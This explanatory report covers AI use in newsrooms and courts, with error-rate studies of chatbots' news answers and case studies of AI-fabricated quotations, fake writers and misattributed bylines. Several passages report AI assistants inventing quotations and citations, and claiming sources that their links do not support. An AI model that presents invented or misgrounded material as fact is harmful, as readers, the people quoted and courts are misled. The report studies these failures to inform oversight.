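# Delegating news production and legal judgement to AI systems: error rates, over-reliance and accountability

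## What are newsrooms and courts handing over to AI?

Delegation means letting an AI system do work that an institution then publishes, files or enforces as its own. A reporter delegates when she has ChatGPT summarise a council report and prints the summary. Lawyers, court staff and judges delegate when they ask a research tool for precedents or for a first draft of an order. Most of these systems are language models or AI assistants, which are consumer products built on language models, such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

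### Why fluent text can be false

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again. During training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers. The resulting text is largely accurate because true statements are often the likely ones, but the model computes only what is likely and does not look up facts.

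Nearly all legal citations follow one pattern: two party names, a volume number, a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model's training text contains so many examples that the model reproduces the pattern easily, but an obscure case may appear there once or never. When a lawyer asks for a precedent on an unusual point, the model's most likely output may be a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. This is usually called hallucination, which means output stated as fact that is false or has no support in any source. Hallucinated output reads as smoothly as a correct answer because the same process produces both.

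Retrieval-augmented generation is the common remedy. The system searches the web or a database of judgments for the passages that best match the question, then gives them to the model, which uses them to write its answer. This helps with recent events, which the training text cannot contain, and gives the reader links to open. It doesn't help if the search returns the wrong case, a case that a higher court has since overruled, or a news story without its later correction. The model also still writes by next-token prediction, so the passages make a faithful sentence more likely but don't guarantee it. The system can therefore attach a real link to a claim that the linked page does not contain.

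The resulting errors differ in how much work it takes to find them.

| Error | What it is | What a checker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A case, law, document, event or quotation that does not exist (a fabricated citation, if it is a reference) | Search for it |
| Misgrounded citation | A reference to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it | Open the source and read it |
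| Misquotation | Words credited to a person or text that differ from the real ones | Compare with the recording or the original |
| Outdated fact | A statement that used to be true | Look for later events or rulings |
| Omission | A missing fact or qualification that changes the meaning | Read the whole source, or know the subject |
| Opinion given as fact | A contested view, or one side's argument, in the voice of settled fact | Trace who holds the view |

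Fabrications are the easiest errors to prove, which may be part of why they are so prominent in public discussion. Omissions are harder to prove because they leave nothing to search for. The types of error also overlap in practice. *AI in journalism*, Tobitt's (2026) running list of such cases for the trade publication Press Gazette, reports that The New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, though he had not used those words. A checker who only asked whether the sentence sounded like Poilievre's position might well have passed it.

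### Finding, drafting, deciding

In the lightest form of delegation, the system finds material and a person writes. The Wall Street Journal says it uses AI in complex data-driven investigations. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli, of a Florida federal court, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

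In a heavier form of delegation, the system drafts the text and a person reviews it. Cleveland.com, a local news site in Ohio, says its "Express Desk" uses AI tools to help produce content, which staff review and edit. Federal judges are trying this for jury instructions and for procedural histories, the part of an opinion that recounts how the case reached the court.

Newspapers disagree about whether AI may draft articles. The Financial Times bars generative AI from writing article text except in approved, exceptional cases. In August 2026 it put a disclaimer on a column by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, who had used AI to condense a longer draft. Less than two weeks later, Tobitt reports, the Wall Street Journal defended an opinion piece that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI without disclosing it. The Journal argued that the piece gave his genuine opinion.

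In the most extreme cases, the AI system makes the decision or comes close to it. In news, the main decision is whether to publish. Brown Brothers Media, a network of websites, ran large numbers of AI-generated articles under invented bylines. One article, from April 2026, began with a line the model had generated about having its sources and being about to write the article, which suggests that no editor had read it. The company says that human editors now review and approve everything before publication.

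Courts have handed over less than newsrooms. The established example is the risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or reoffend, to advise judges on bail, sentencing or parole. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on these instruments, most of it American. They stress that a human still makes the final decision, that judges often override the score, and that the effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions has been modest at most. Most of the instruments are much simpler than a language model. The widely discussed Public Safety Assessment adds up points for nine factors, with weights that seem to come from an ordinary logistic regression. Evidence about risk scores therefore helps show how judges treat machine advice, but is of little use for assessing the quality of AI-written legal text.

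These degrees of delegation overlap more than they seem to. For example, a research tool that returns five cases out of fifty also determines which cases the judge will read.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without weighing it against other evidence. Over-reliance occurs when this bias leads someone to accept a wrong answer on a task they would have got right alone.

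An accountability gap exists when a person is harmed and has no way to make anyone explain the harm, correct it or compensate them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes one way this can happen, in which reviewers who receive more submissions than they can examine keep approving them, and the errors they miss harm third parties.

Delegation raises the same problem in news and law because in both, a named person vouches for the text. A newspaper's publisher or editor has editorial responsibility, the duty to answer for what the paper publishes. A lawyer signs the filing and a judge signs the order. Druckenmiller relied on this kind of vouching when he defended his column ("My name is on the piece"). But a name can also appear on work that the person had no part in. In September 2026, a Cleveland.com reporter on her honeymoon found her byline on a story she had neither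 written nor reviewed. The site said it had added her name in error and moved the story to the Express Desk.

Newsrooms and courts also work from sources that outsiders can check, such as transcripts, statutes and published judgments, so researchers can often establish whether a statement is right. Business advice, for example, is much harder to check. Much of the harm from a mistake in either field falls on people who had no part in producing the text, such as the person in the story, the reader, the opposing party or the defendant.

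### How much of this is going on

In a survey by Muck Rack (2026), a company that sells public-relations software, 82% of journalists used at least one AI tool, up from 77% a year earlier. The survey ran from 30 January to 2 March 2026 and kept 897 responses, mainly from the United States. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, at 47%. The 82% also seems to include the use of transcription tools, at 40%, which few people would call writing.

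Cision, another firm in the public-relations business, got similar results when it surveyed 1,899 journalists in 19 markets in January and February 2026 (Radio Ink, *Cuts Nearly Match Misinformation as Journalists' Top Challenge*, 2026). Only 21% used no AI, down from 33% in 2025. The most common uses were brainstorming angles and interview questions (48%), research and fact-checking (43%), and transcription or summarising (41%), according to Abramo's article for Cision, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (2026). Cision recruited through its own media database and newswire network, so this is not a random sample of the profession.

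Much less AI text gets published. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), the largest audit of American newspapers, covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers put online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram 2.0, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% together. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector.

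AI use is very uneven. The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 27.7% for weather stories and 5.2% for crime and justice. For articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish, it was 31%. At the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post, Pangram flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites a separate audit that applied several detectors to over 40,000 news articles and also found that local outlets and college papers were adopting AI fastest.

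Only 1,453 of the 34,608 writers in the newspaper audit, about 4%, had any flagged article. This is probably consistent with the finding that 82% of journalists use AI, because the two figures cover different groups of journalists and a detector classifies only wording. If a reporter uses AI to find a document or transcribe an interview and then writes the story herself, there is nothing for the detector to flag. According to the survey evidence, this is the more common way to use AI.

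How far to trust the 9.1% depends on the detector's errors. Pangram's maker puts its false-positive rate on news, the share of human articles that it wrongly flags, at 0.001%. A University of Chicago test found 0.08%, and at most 0.33% of AI-written news slipping through, as Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* reports. Russell and colleagues added a check of their own on opinion pieces from before December 2022, when ChatGPT was barely out: Pangram flagged 5 of 5,029, or 0.10%. A standard correction turns a flagged share into an estimate of the true one:

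true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Adjusting the headline figure of 9.1% for error rates of 0.10% and 0.33% gives about 9.0%. However, a second detector, GPTZero, classed as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated. If that held for every flagged article, the share that both tools label AI-generated would be nearer 7%. The sample left out mixed articles, which are presumably harder to classify. A range of 7% to 9% seems fair for the summer of 2025. The project's website, AI News Audit (2025), has since added articles up to 12 June 2026 and rescored the collection with a newer version of Pangram, but its update notes give no new overall share.

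A detector's error rate also doesn't carry over from one kind of text to another. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a related tool, Open Pangram, on archived English-language webpages. It flagged 1.09% of .com pages from January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, which suggests a false-positive rate around ten times that for newspaper opinion pieces. In the July 2026 sample of 10,000 pages, it flagged 10% overall and over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) argues that a detector score is a noisy measurement of something nobody can observe directly, and should not serve as a label. These tools are therefore better suited to estimating the share of AI text in a large collection than to proving that a particular writer used AI.

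Readers of the flagged articles mostly had no way of knowing that AI may have been used. Russell and colleagues read 200 of the articles by hand, each from a different newspaper, and found that 193 disclosed no AI use. They found no public AI policy at 186 of the newspapers, and two of the others banned AI. In the wider media, an average of 24% of people across nine countries said they had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). That figure relies on people's memory and can't show how much AI content was unlabelled.

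CNews' *Почти каждая пятая статья в российских СМИ имеет признаки ИИ-генерации* (2026) ("Almost every fifth article in Russian media shows signs of AI generation") reports on a study of about 254,600 articles from 174 outlets. Detectors flagged 18% of articles in the second quarter of 2026, compared with at most 0.08% in any quarter before ChatGPT. The 18% is higher than the American audit's share, but the two are not comparable because the Russian study used different thresholds and left out short news items. The figures come from a press release by an online school whose co-founder ran the study.

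In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges in their study population (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026). Of the 112 who replied, 61.6% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research, at 30% for the judges themselves and 39.8% for others in their chambers. They favoured tools inside established legal databases over general assistants such as ChatGPT.

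The survey's main weakness is its 22.3% response rate. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer, or those who use it may have been reluctant to admit it. If none of the non-respondents had ever used an AI tool, the share of sampled judges who had would be about 14%, though that is an extreme assumption. Rules in chambers vary widely. About a third of the judges permit or encourage AI use, 20.4% formally prohibit it, and 24.1% have no official policy. Nearly half (45.5%) said that court administration had not provided any training.

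Bloomberg Law reported in March 2026 that lawyers are ahead of the courts in adopting AI, but this was a journalist's comparison, not a measured rate. There is firmer evidence on self-represented litigants, people who appear in court without a lawyer, from the text of their filings. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings using stylistic indicators of AI drafting, with a threshold based on complaints from before generative AI became widely available. The indicators flagged 13.9% of later complaints that litigants wrote themselves without a standard form, after subtracting the share flagged in the earlier complaints. The flagged complaints cited more legal authorities than the rest and came disproportionately from first-time filers.

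## How often do AI systems get the news wrong?

The most often quoted figure is 45%, from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the study, public broadcasters had their own journalists grade AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), misleadingly presents 45% as the share of the time that assistants misrepresent the news. More than half of the answers counted in the 45% had no significant problem with accuracy. Of all answers, 20% had major accuracy problems and 81% had a flaw of some kind.

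### What the broadcasters did

The organisers first chose 30 questions. They started from common searches by BBC audiences, added EBU data, and kept the questions that the largest number of participating broadcasters had covered. Examples are "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

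Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use DW sources where possible" for Deutsche Welle. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test.

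The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked the questions in both Finnish and Swedish, so each of the four assistants received 23 sets of 30 questions, making 2,760 possible answers in total. Refusals, technical failures and absent graders reduced this to 2,709. Some broadcasters also asked about local stories, which brought the total to just over 3,000, but the main percentages use only the 2,709.

The 271 journalists who graded the answers did not know which assistant had written which. They rated each answer on five criteria.

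| Criterion | What the journalist judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the answer gives sources and they support its claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotations are right | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer makes clear which is which | 6% |
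| Editorialisation | Whether the assistant adds a point of view and credits it to the broadcaster | About 6% of answers that used the broadcaster's material |
| Any of these | | 45% |

For each criterion, the journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An issue was significant if it materially affected that aspect of the answer. For accuracy, this meant errors that "could materially mislead the reader". Smaller problems counted as "some issues", and the 81% figure includes them. The rows add up to more than 45% because one answer can have significant issues on several criteria.

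### How much of the 45% is Gemini?

Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It produced 483 of the study's 848 sourcing failures, or 57%. Leaving it out gives:

(160 + 104 + 101) / (678 + 675 + 681) = 365 / 2,034 ≈ 18%

The sourcing failure rate is 31% when Gemini is included and 18% when it is excluded. Excluding Gemini also lowers the share of answers with a significant issue of any kind from 45% to about 34%.

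Gemini gave no link to a specific article or programme in 42% of its answers, and made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to check in 54%. For example, when the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited its explanation to CBC News, but none of its five links led there. The BBC/EBU team suspects that some of these problems arose because the questions requested a particular broadcaster's material and Gemini only claimed to use it. If so, people who don't request a particular source would see these problems less often.

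An answer with a missing link is hard to check but can still be accurate. Gemini had the lowest rate of significant problems with factual accuracy, at 14% of answers, compared with 16% for Perplexity, 18% for Copilot and 20% for ChatGPT. When inaccurate quotations are included, the rates for all four assistants are between 18% and 22%.

Many of the factual errors were outdated facts. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, about a month after his death. Copilot's answer also gave the date he died. Other errors came from misreading a good source. Gemini cited a White House page for the claim that American tariffs covered "fentanyl-related items", but the page described tariffs meant to punish countries for not stopping fentanyl trafficking.

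Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity reworded one quotation and gave two more that the BBC could not find anywhere.

The overall rate also depends on the choice of questions, and a different set of 30 could easily have moved it by several points. Excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

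### Did the assistants improve after the first BBC study?

The BBC had run a similar test alone in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. It found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. Among the BBC's own answers in the later test, which give the fairer comparison, the share fell to 37% of 237. The later test's overall figure of 45% is not comparable because it covers many broadcasters and languages.

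If the answers are independent, the margin of error puts that 14-point fall between about 6 and 22 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the fall in significant accuracy issues from 31% to 25% could be chance. Most of that fall came from Gemini, which went from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve.

The clearest gain was in separating opinion from fact, where the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 12% to 3%. Deborah Turness, the chief executive of BBC News and Current Affairs, had complained about this problem after the first round, Press Gazette reported. The number of answers without any direct link fell from 25 to one. The share with significant context problems fell from 22% to 13%, though Copilot and Perplexity stayed about the same.

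Two changes in the method make the comparison less certain. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, and the second used free ones, which probably made the progress look smaller than it was. But the organisers of the larger study had to choose their questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing. Assistants struggle with such stories, so this probably exaggerated the progress. Nobody has measured either effect.

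### Should the broadcasters have been the judges?

The graders did not know which assistant they were grading, but they knew the answer came from an AI system and was supposed to draw on their employer's work. The broadcasters they work for also have a stake in the result, since they want regulators to act on AI companies, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media groups suing OpenAI.

Journalists who grade answers about their own outlet's material have the advantage of knowing the original. A BBC journalist noticed that ChatGPT placed the reopening of a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when according to the BBC's article the new investigation began during his appeal. That familiarity can also make small differences look large. Spain's RTVE objected that ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" where the source had suggested a lack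 of "preparation", a change that many readers would probably not feel misled by.

Project teams rechecked every significant issue, which should have removed some unfair verdicts. The method did not include a similar check of answers that graders had passed, or a second, independent rating of each answer, so it is unclear how often two journalists would have agreed. There was also no control group of human-written answers, which would have shown how often the same graders found significant issues in human work.

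A smaller Polish study gives some support to the overall result. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a readership research company, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 60 questions each and presented the results in January 2026. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* ("How artificial intelligence distorts the news") that 46% of answers had a significant issue and 19% had a serious accuracy problem. The study's 27% figure for sourcing appears to be the average of ChatGPT and Perplexity alone, as Gemini's result is given only as "no sources", so it may not be comparable with the broadcasters' 31%.

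The assistants in the broadcasters' study are now well out of date. The free ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there seems to have been no further international round.

### Newer tests of same-day news

On questions with one right answer, more recent models do much better. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turned each day's BBC stories in six languages into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in total over 14 days in February 2026. Six models answered them with web search switched on. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, which is older and smaller, got 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead doesn't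 mean much.

Multiple choice makes the task easier because a model that finds roughly the right article can often pick the right option. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day test in April, the best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13%, and the average drop was 16–17%. The best systems' error rate for someone typing in a question is therefore probably closer to 15–20% than to 5–10%.

In over 70% of the errors, the model's search found the wrong article or nothing relevant. When the model had the right article, it almost always answered correctly. Search failures also help explain why accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89–91% in the other languages, because models answering Hindi questions cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. These errors should be rarer when a reporter gives the model the document herself, but the model's summary can still leave out something important,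 and a multiple-choice question about one detail won't reveal that.

The models were much less reliable when the question contained a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in real stories, as a user might by misremembering, accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most susceptible model accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

### Do chatbots repeat false claims?

Ten leading chatbots repeated 18% of the false claims they were tested on in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, according to *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Over the same year, the share of prompts they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share on which they neither refused nor repeated the claim therefore also rose, from 51% to 65%. Counting only the prompts they answered, the share of false answers rose less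 steeply, from 26% to 35%.

NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate above 28% in January 2026 for 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2. Each of these audits uses only a small number of claims, which NewsGuard picks from those already spreading online. The results therefore show how chatbots handle propaganda and rumour, and aren't an error rate for ordinary news questions.

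Products also rank differently on different tests, so an editor who chooses a tool based on only one test could be badly misled. The Decoder reported that in the August 2025 audit, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims and Gemini 17%, the two best results. Perplexity repeated almost half. In the broadcasters' study a few months earlier, Perplexity had the fewest significant issues and Gemini by far the most.

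NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with ordinary search engines. Researchers took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. In mid-July 2026 they put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, without specifying the model versions. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. They also failed outright less often than the search engines. A search engine was counted as failing if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood.

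The AI summaries above search results did worse than the plain links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of theirs. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and links. Its point about rarity is fair and applies to all tests of this type.

### Do the links lead anywhere?

Every day in September 2025, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important Quebec stories of the day, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that of the 839 links they gave, 311 led to an article, 239 were incomplete and 140 did not work. The remaining 18% were invented or led to sites that were not news, such as a government page. The chatbot's summary matched the article for 142 of the 311 working links,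 or 17% of all links.

These results are very poor, but one person did the grading, and producing a ranked digest with exact links is harder than answering a single question. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, look much better on a related measure. According to a Washington University in St. Louis paper that NPR cites, the linked sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in the Overviews. Only a small fraction of these unsupported claims were fabrications.

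### Why longer answers fail more often

The unit of counting matters a great deal here. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error, in a May 2026 study by the company Forum AI. For Grok it was nearly 52%. An answer with n separate claims, each with a probability p of being wrong, contains at least one error with probability:

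1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each answer contains 20 claims and errors are independent, a system that gets only about 2.2% of its claims wrong would have at least one error in 36% of its answers.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same study in more detail. The study covered GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as of 10 May 2026. Experienced journalists, policy specialists and intelligence analysts wrote the standards, and AI judges applied them to answers to about 3,100 prompts. The fact-checking standard was lenient. A claim counted as false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, so doubtful claims passed.

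Some other standards are more open to dispute. The Straits Times reports that the chatbots cited state-controlled sources in 35% of foreign-policy answers, but the benchmark puts Al Jazeera in that category along with Russia's RT. The fact-checking judge also ran partly on GPT-5.5, one of the models being tested. Wilde and colleagues compared their judges with human experts on fresh examples to guard against faulty judging, a check that most studies of AI news answers lack.

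A single test also misses changes from one day to the next. The British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 civic questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, says that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and that none repeated the main falsehood behind the more sensitive topics. But some presented old figures as current, and several gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

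The newest models named in these tests are the four from May 2026, and there seems to be no published news error rate for those released since. All of the tests concern chatbots or search tools answering the public, so their error rates don't measure how often a model errs when a journalist uses it to summarise a council report or court judgment.

### How often do newspapers get it wrong?

Researchers usually study newspaper errors by sending a published story to the people it names or quotes and asking them what is wrong with it, a method that goes back to Mitchell Charnley's work in Minneapolis in the 1930s. In the largest American study of this type, *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 news sources cited in 14 newspapers. The sources found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories.

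That figure includes complaints about judgement, such as emphasis or missing information. In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Colin Porlezza, Maier and Stephan Russ-Mohl (2012) counted only factual errors and put the rate at 48% for American newspapers, 52% for Italian and 60% for Swiss.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 45% from the broadcasters' study, so they don't show that AI assistants are no worse than reporters. The newspaper studies count any error, however small, while the 45% covers only significant issues and includes bad links. The closest match is the share of AI answers with any accuracy issue, minor or significant. In the BBC/EBU study this was 1,304 of 2,709, which is also 48%.

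Even these two figures aren't comparable enough to show how much better or worse AI is. A person quoted in a story knows things no outside grader could check, such as what she said on the phone, but she may also call a fair, unflattering account an error. A newspaper story usually contains more claims than a short AI answer, so it has more chances to be wrong. It also reports things for the first time, while the assistants were mostly repeating facts that journalists had already gathered.

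Because of this last difference, some AI errors go uncounted. If an assistant repeats a newspaper's factual error, a grader who compares the answer with the article will probably mark it correct. The assistant's measured errors are therefore mostly in addition to the newspaper's own. The newspaper figures are also old, so they are weak evidence about newsrooms in 2026.

The BBC/EBU report acknowledges that all media organisations make occasional errors, but argues that they have robust processes to identify and correct them. However, Maier's *Setting the Record Straight* (2007) found that ten American dailies had published corrections for fewer than 2% of the stories that their own sources had called factually wrong.

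## What goes wrong when newsrooms use AI to produce copy?

Consumer assistants answer the public directly, but in a newsroom a reporter and an editor can normally catch an AI system's error before it is published. In most of the documented cases, the error was published because nobody compared the output with the recording, speech or document it was based on.

### A transcript of a confrontation that never happened

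On 12 April 2026 the Liberty Times, a major Taiwanese daily, wrongly reported that Yang Chih-yu, a potential candidate for Taipei city council, had confronted a rival, Hsu Fu, at a campaign event. According to Lingua Sinica's *Taking Liberties with AI*, the reporter, Karen Tshuà, was covering two campaign events at once. She uploaded a colleague's audio to an AI tool, told it only to transcribe, and filed her story without going back to the recording. Because the audio was a colleague's, she may have had no memory of the event to check the text against.

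Lingua Sinica doesn't name the tool. Conventional speech-recognition software mostly gets individual words wrong. A language model that accepts audio can also produce a coherent scene that isn't in the recording, which fits this case better. Hsu suggested that the reporter might have caused the error by giving the tool material from both events at once, or even by asking it for drama, but he had no evidence for either.

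Hsu also attacked the paper's editors for letting the story through. The Liberty Times reworded the story and its headline, and the next day it expressed regret to the candidates and readers. It did not mention AI or explain how the error had happened. It emphasised that the reporter had corrected the story and apologised, and Tshuà herself took all the blame.

### Quotations nobody said

Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, was in bed with a fever in February 2026 when he worked on a story about the engineer Scott Shambaugh. He tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract exact passages from his source material. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT for help understanding why. By his own account, reported in Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and used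 it as direct quotation. He had not checked the quotations against the original.

Shambaugh noticed the quotations because he had never said them. Ars Technica took the article down two days after publishing it, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), which replaced the article, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations a serious failure and said a review of recent work had found no further problems.

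Peter Vandermeersch repeatedly made a similar mistake. He had edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and run the Irish division of the publisher Mediahuis, which then made him its "Journalism and Society" fellow. In late 2025 he started a newsletter about journalism. He explains in Press and Democracy's *I am admitting my mistake* that he used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook tool to summarise reports, then wrote from the summaries without checking the quotations in them.

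*Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Menno van den Bos, a freelance journalist, investigated for NRC after he could not trace some of the quotations. He found "dozens" of false ones in 15 of 53 articles. Mediahuis and Vandermeersch then suspended Vandermeersch's fellowship.

Vandermeersch says he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted rejects this in *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Vandermeersch had quoted eight people from the magazine's issue on the future of journalism, but none of them appeared in it, so there was nothing to paraphrase. He also admits that he knew some quotations were wrong before NRC published its findings and had not corrected them.

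The New York Times attributed a false quotation to Pierre Poilievre after a reporter used AI to find his latest public remarks, a spokesperson told Cyca (2026) for *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations transcribed from it. The reporter, Canada bureau chief Matina Stevis-Gridneff, used one without checking it against the video.

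The invented remark called members of parliament who had left Poilievre's party "turncoats" and urged them to resign and fight by-elections. The real remark that replaced it was milder and proposed instead that voters should be able to petition to remove such members. On 15 April 2026, the day after publication, a reader who had searched Poilievre's March speeches for the quotation asked about it on the social network Bluesky. The Times corrected the article on 1 May and told Cyca that the reporter was not a regular Bluesky user. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that the quotation had also run in print by then, on page A7.

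The Times's policy already required that any use of generative AI start from information its journalists had vetted, and that editors review the result. In its correction, the Times said only that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned.

Quotation marks in a language model's output don't guarantee that the words were copied correctly. Editors at Cleveland.com, who have AI draft stories from reporters' notes, found that it was most likely to get quotations wrong, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

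### Writers who don't exist

In 2025 Wired published an article by a supposed freelance journalist, "Margaux Blanchard", and later retracted it. Whoever was behind the name had apparently used AI to produce the article. Tobitt reports that the editors had not confirmed that the writer was real, and that the deception came to light when an invoice didn't match the name. In 2026 the Mississippi Free Press discovered a fake columnist in the same way. Invoices are a poor safeguard because they only expose impostors who make mistakes in their paperwork.

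In September 2025, Business Insider retracted dozens of stories by a freelancer it suspected of using a false name to pitch AI-generated work, according to *An Ohio newspaper has a new star writer. It isn’t human*, a Washington Post report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review.

A real writer can cause the same trouble if everyone who handles the copy afterwards assumes someone else has checked it. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, used AI to produce a summer reading list for the syndication company King Features. The Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer both ran it in 2025, in a supplement that also quoted invented experts. Some of the books on the list did not exist, though they were attributed to real authors. Looking up the titles would have exposed the fake ones. Both papers apologised.

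Alex Preston admitted using AI for parts of a book review he wrote for the New York Times in February 2026, after it emerged that the tool had copied from a Guardian review of the same book. Checking the review's facts would not have revealed the copying.

Invented sources can also spread to many outlets. Tobitt reports that publications including Forbes, Vice and Glamour quoted a supposed art therapist, "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", more than 30 times in a few months. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts, removed her profile after finding that her details were false.

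### Reporters' names on AI copy

While reporter Kaitlin Durbin was on her honeymoon, Cleveland.com put her byline on an AI-assisted story about a county law director stepping down. Durbin complained on X on 7 September 2026, according to Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*, and the site corrected the byline.

The editor, Chris Quinn, called the false byline a simple mistake caused by a miscommunication between two editors, in a statement quoted by Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026). Nobody seems to have reported a factual error in the story, and if Quinn is right, the byline error was human. It still exposed a gap in the checking. Quinn had said in February that the reporter gives each AI-drafted story from the rewrite desk a final review, but the reporter named on this one had never seen it.

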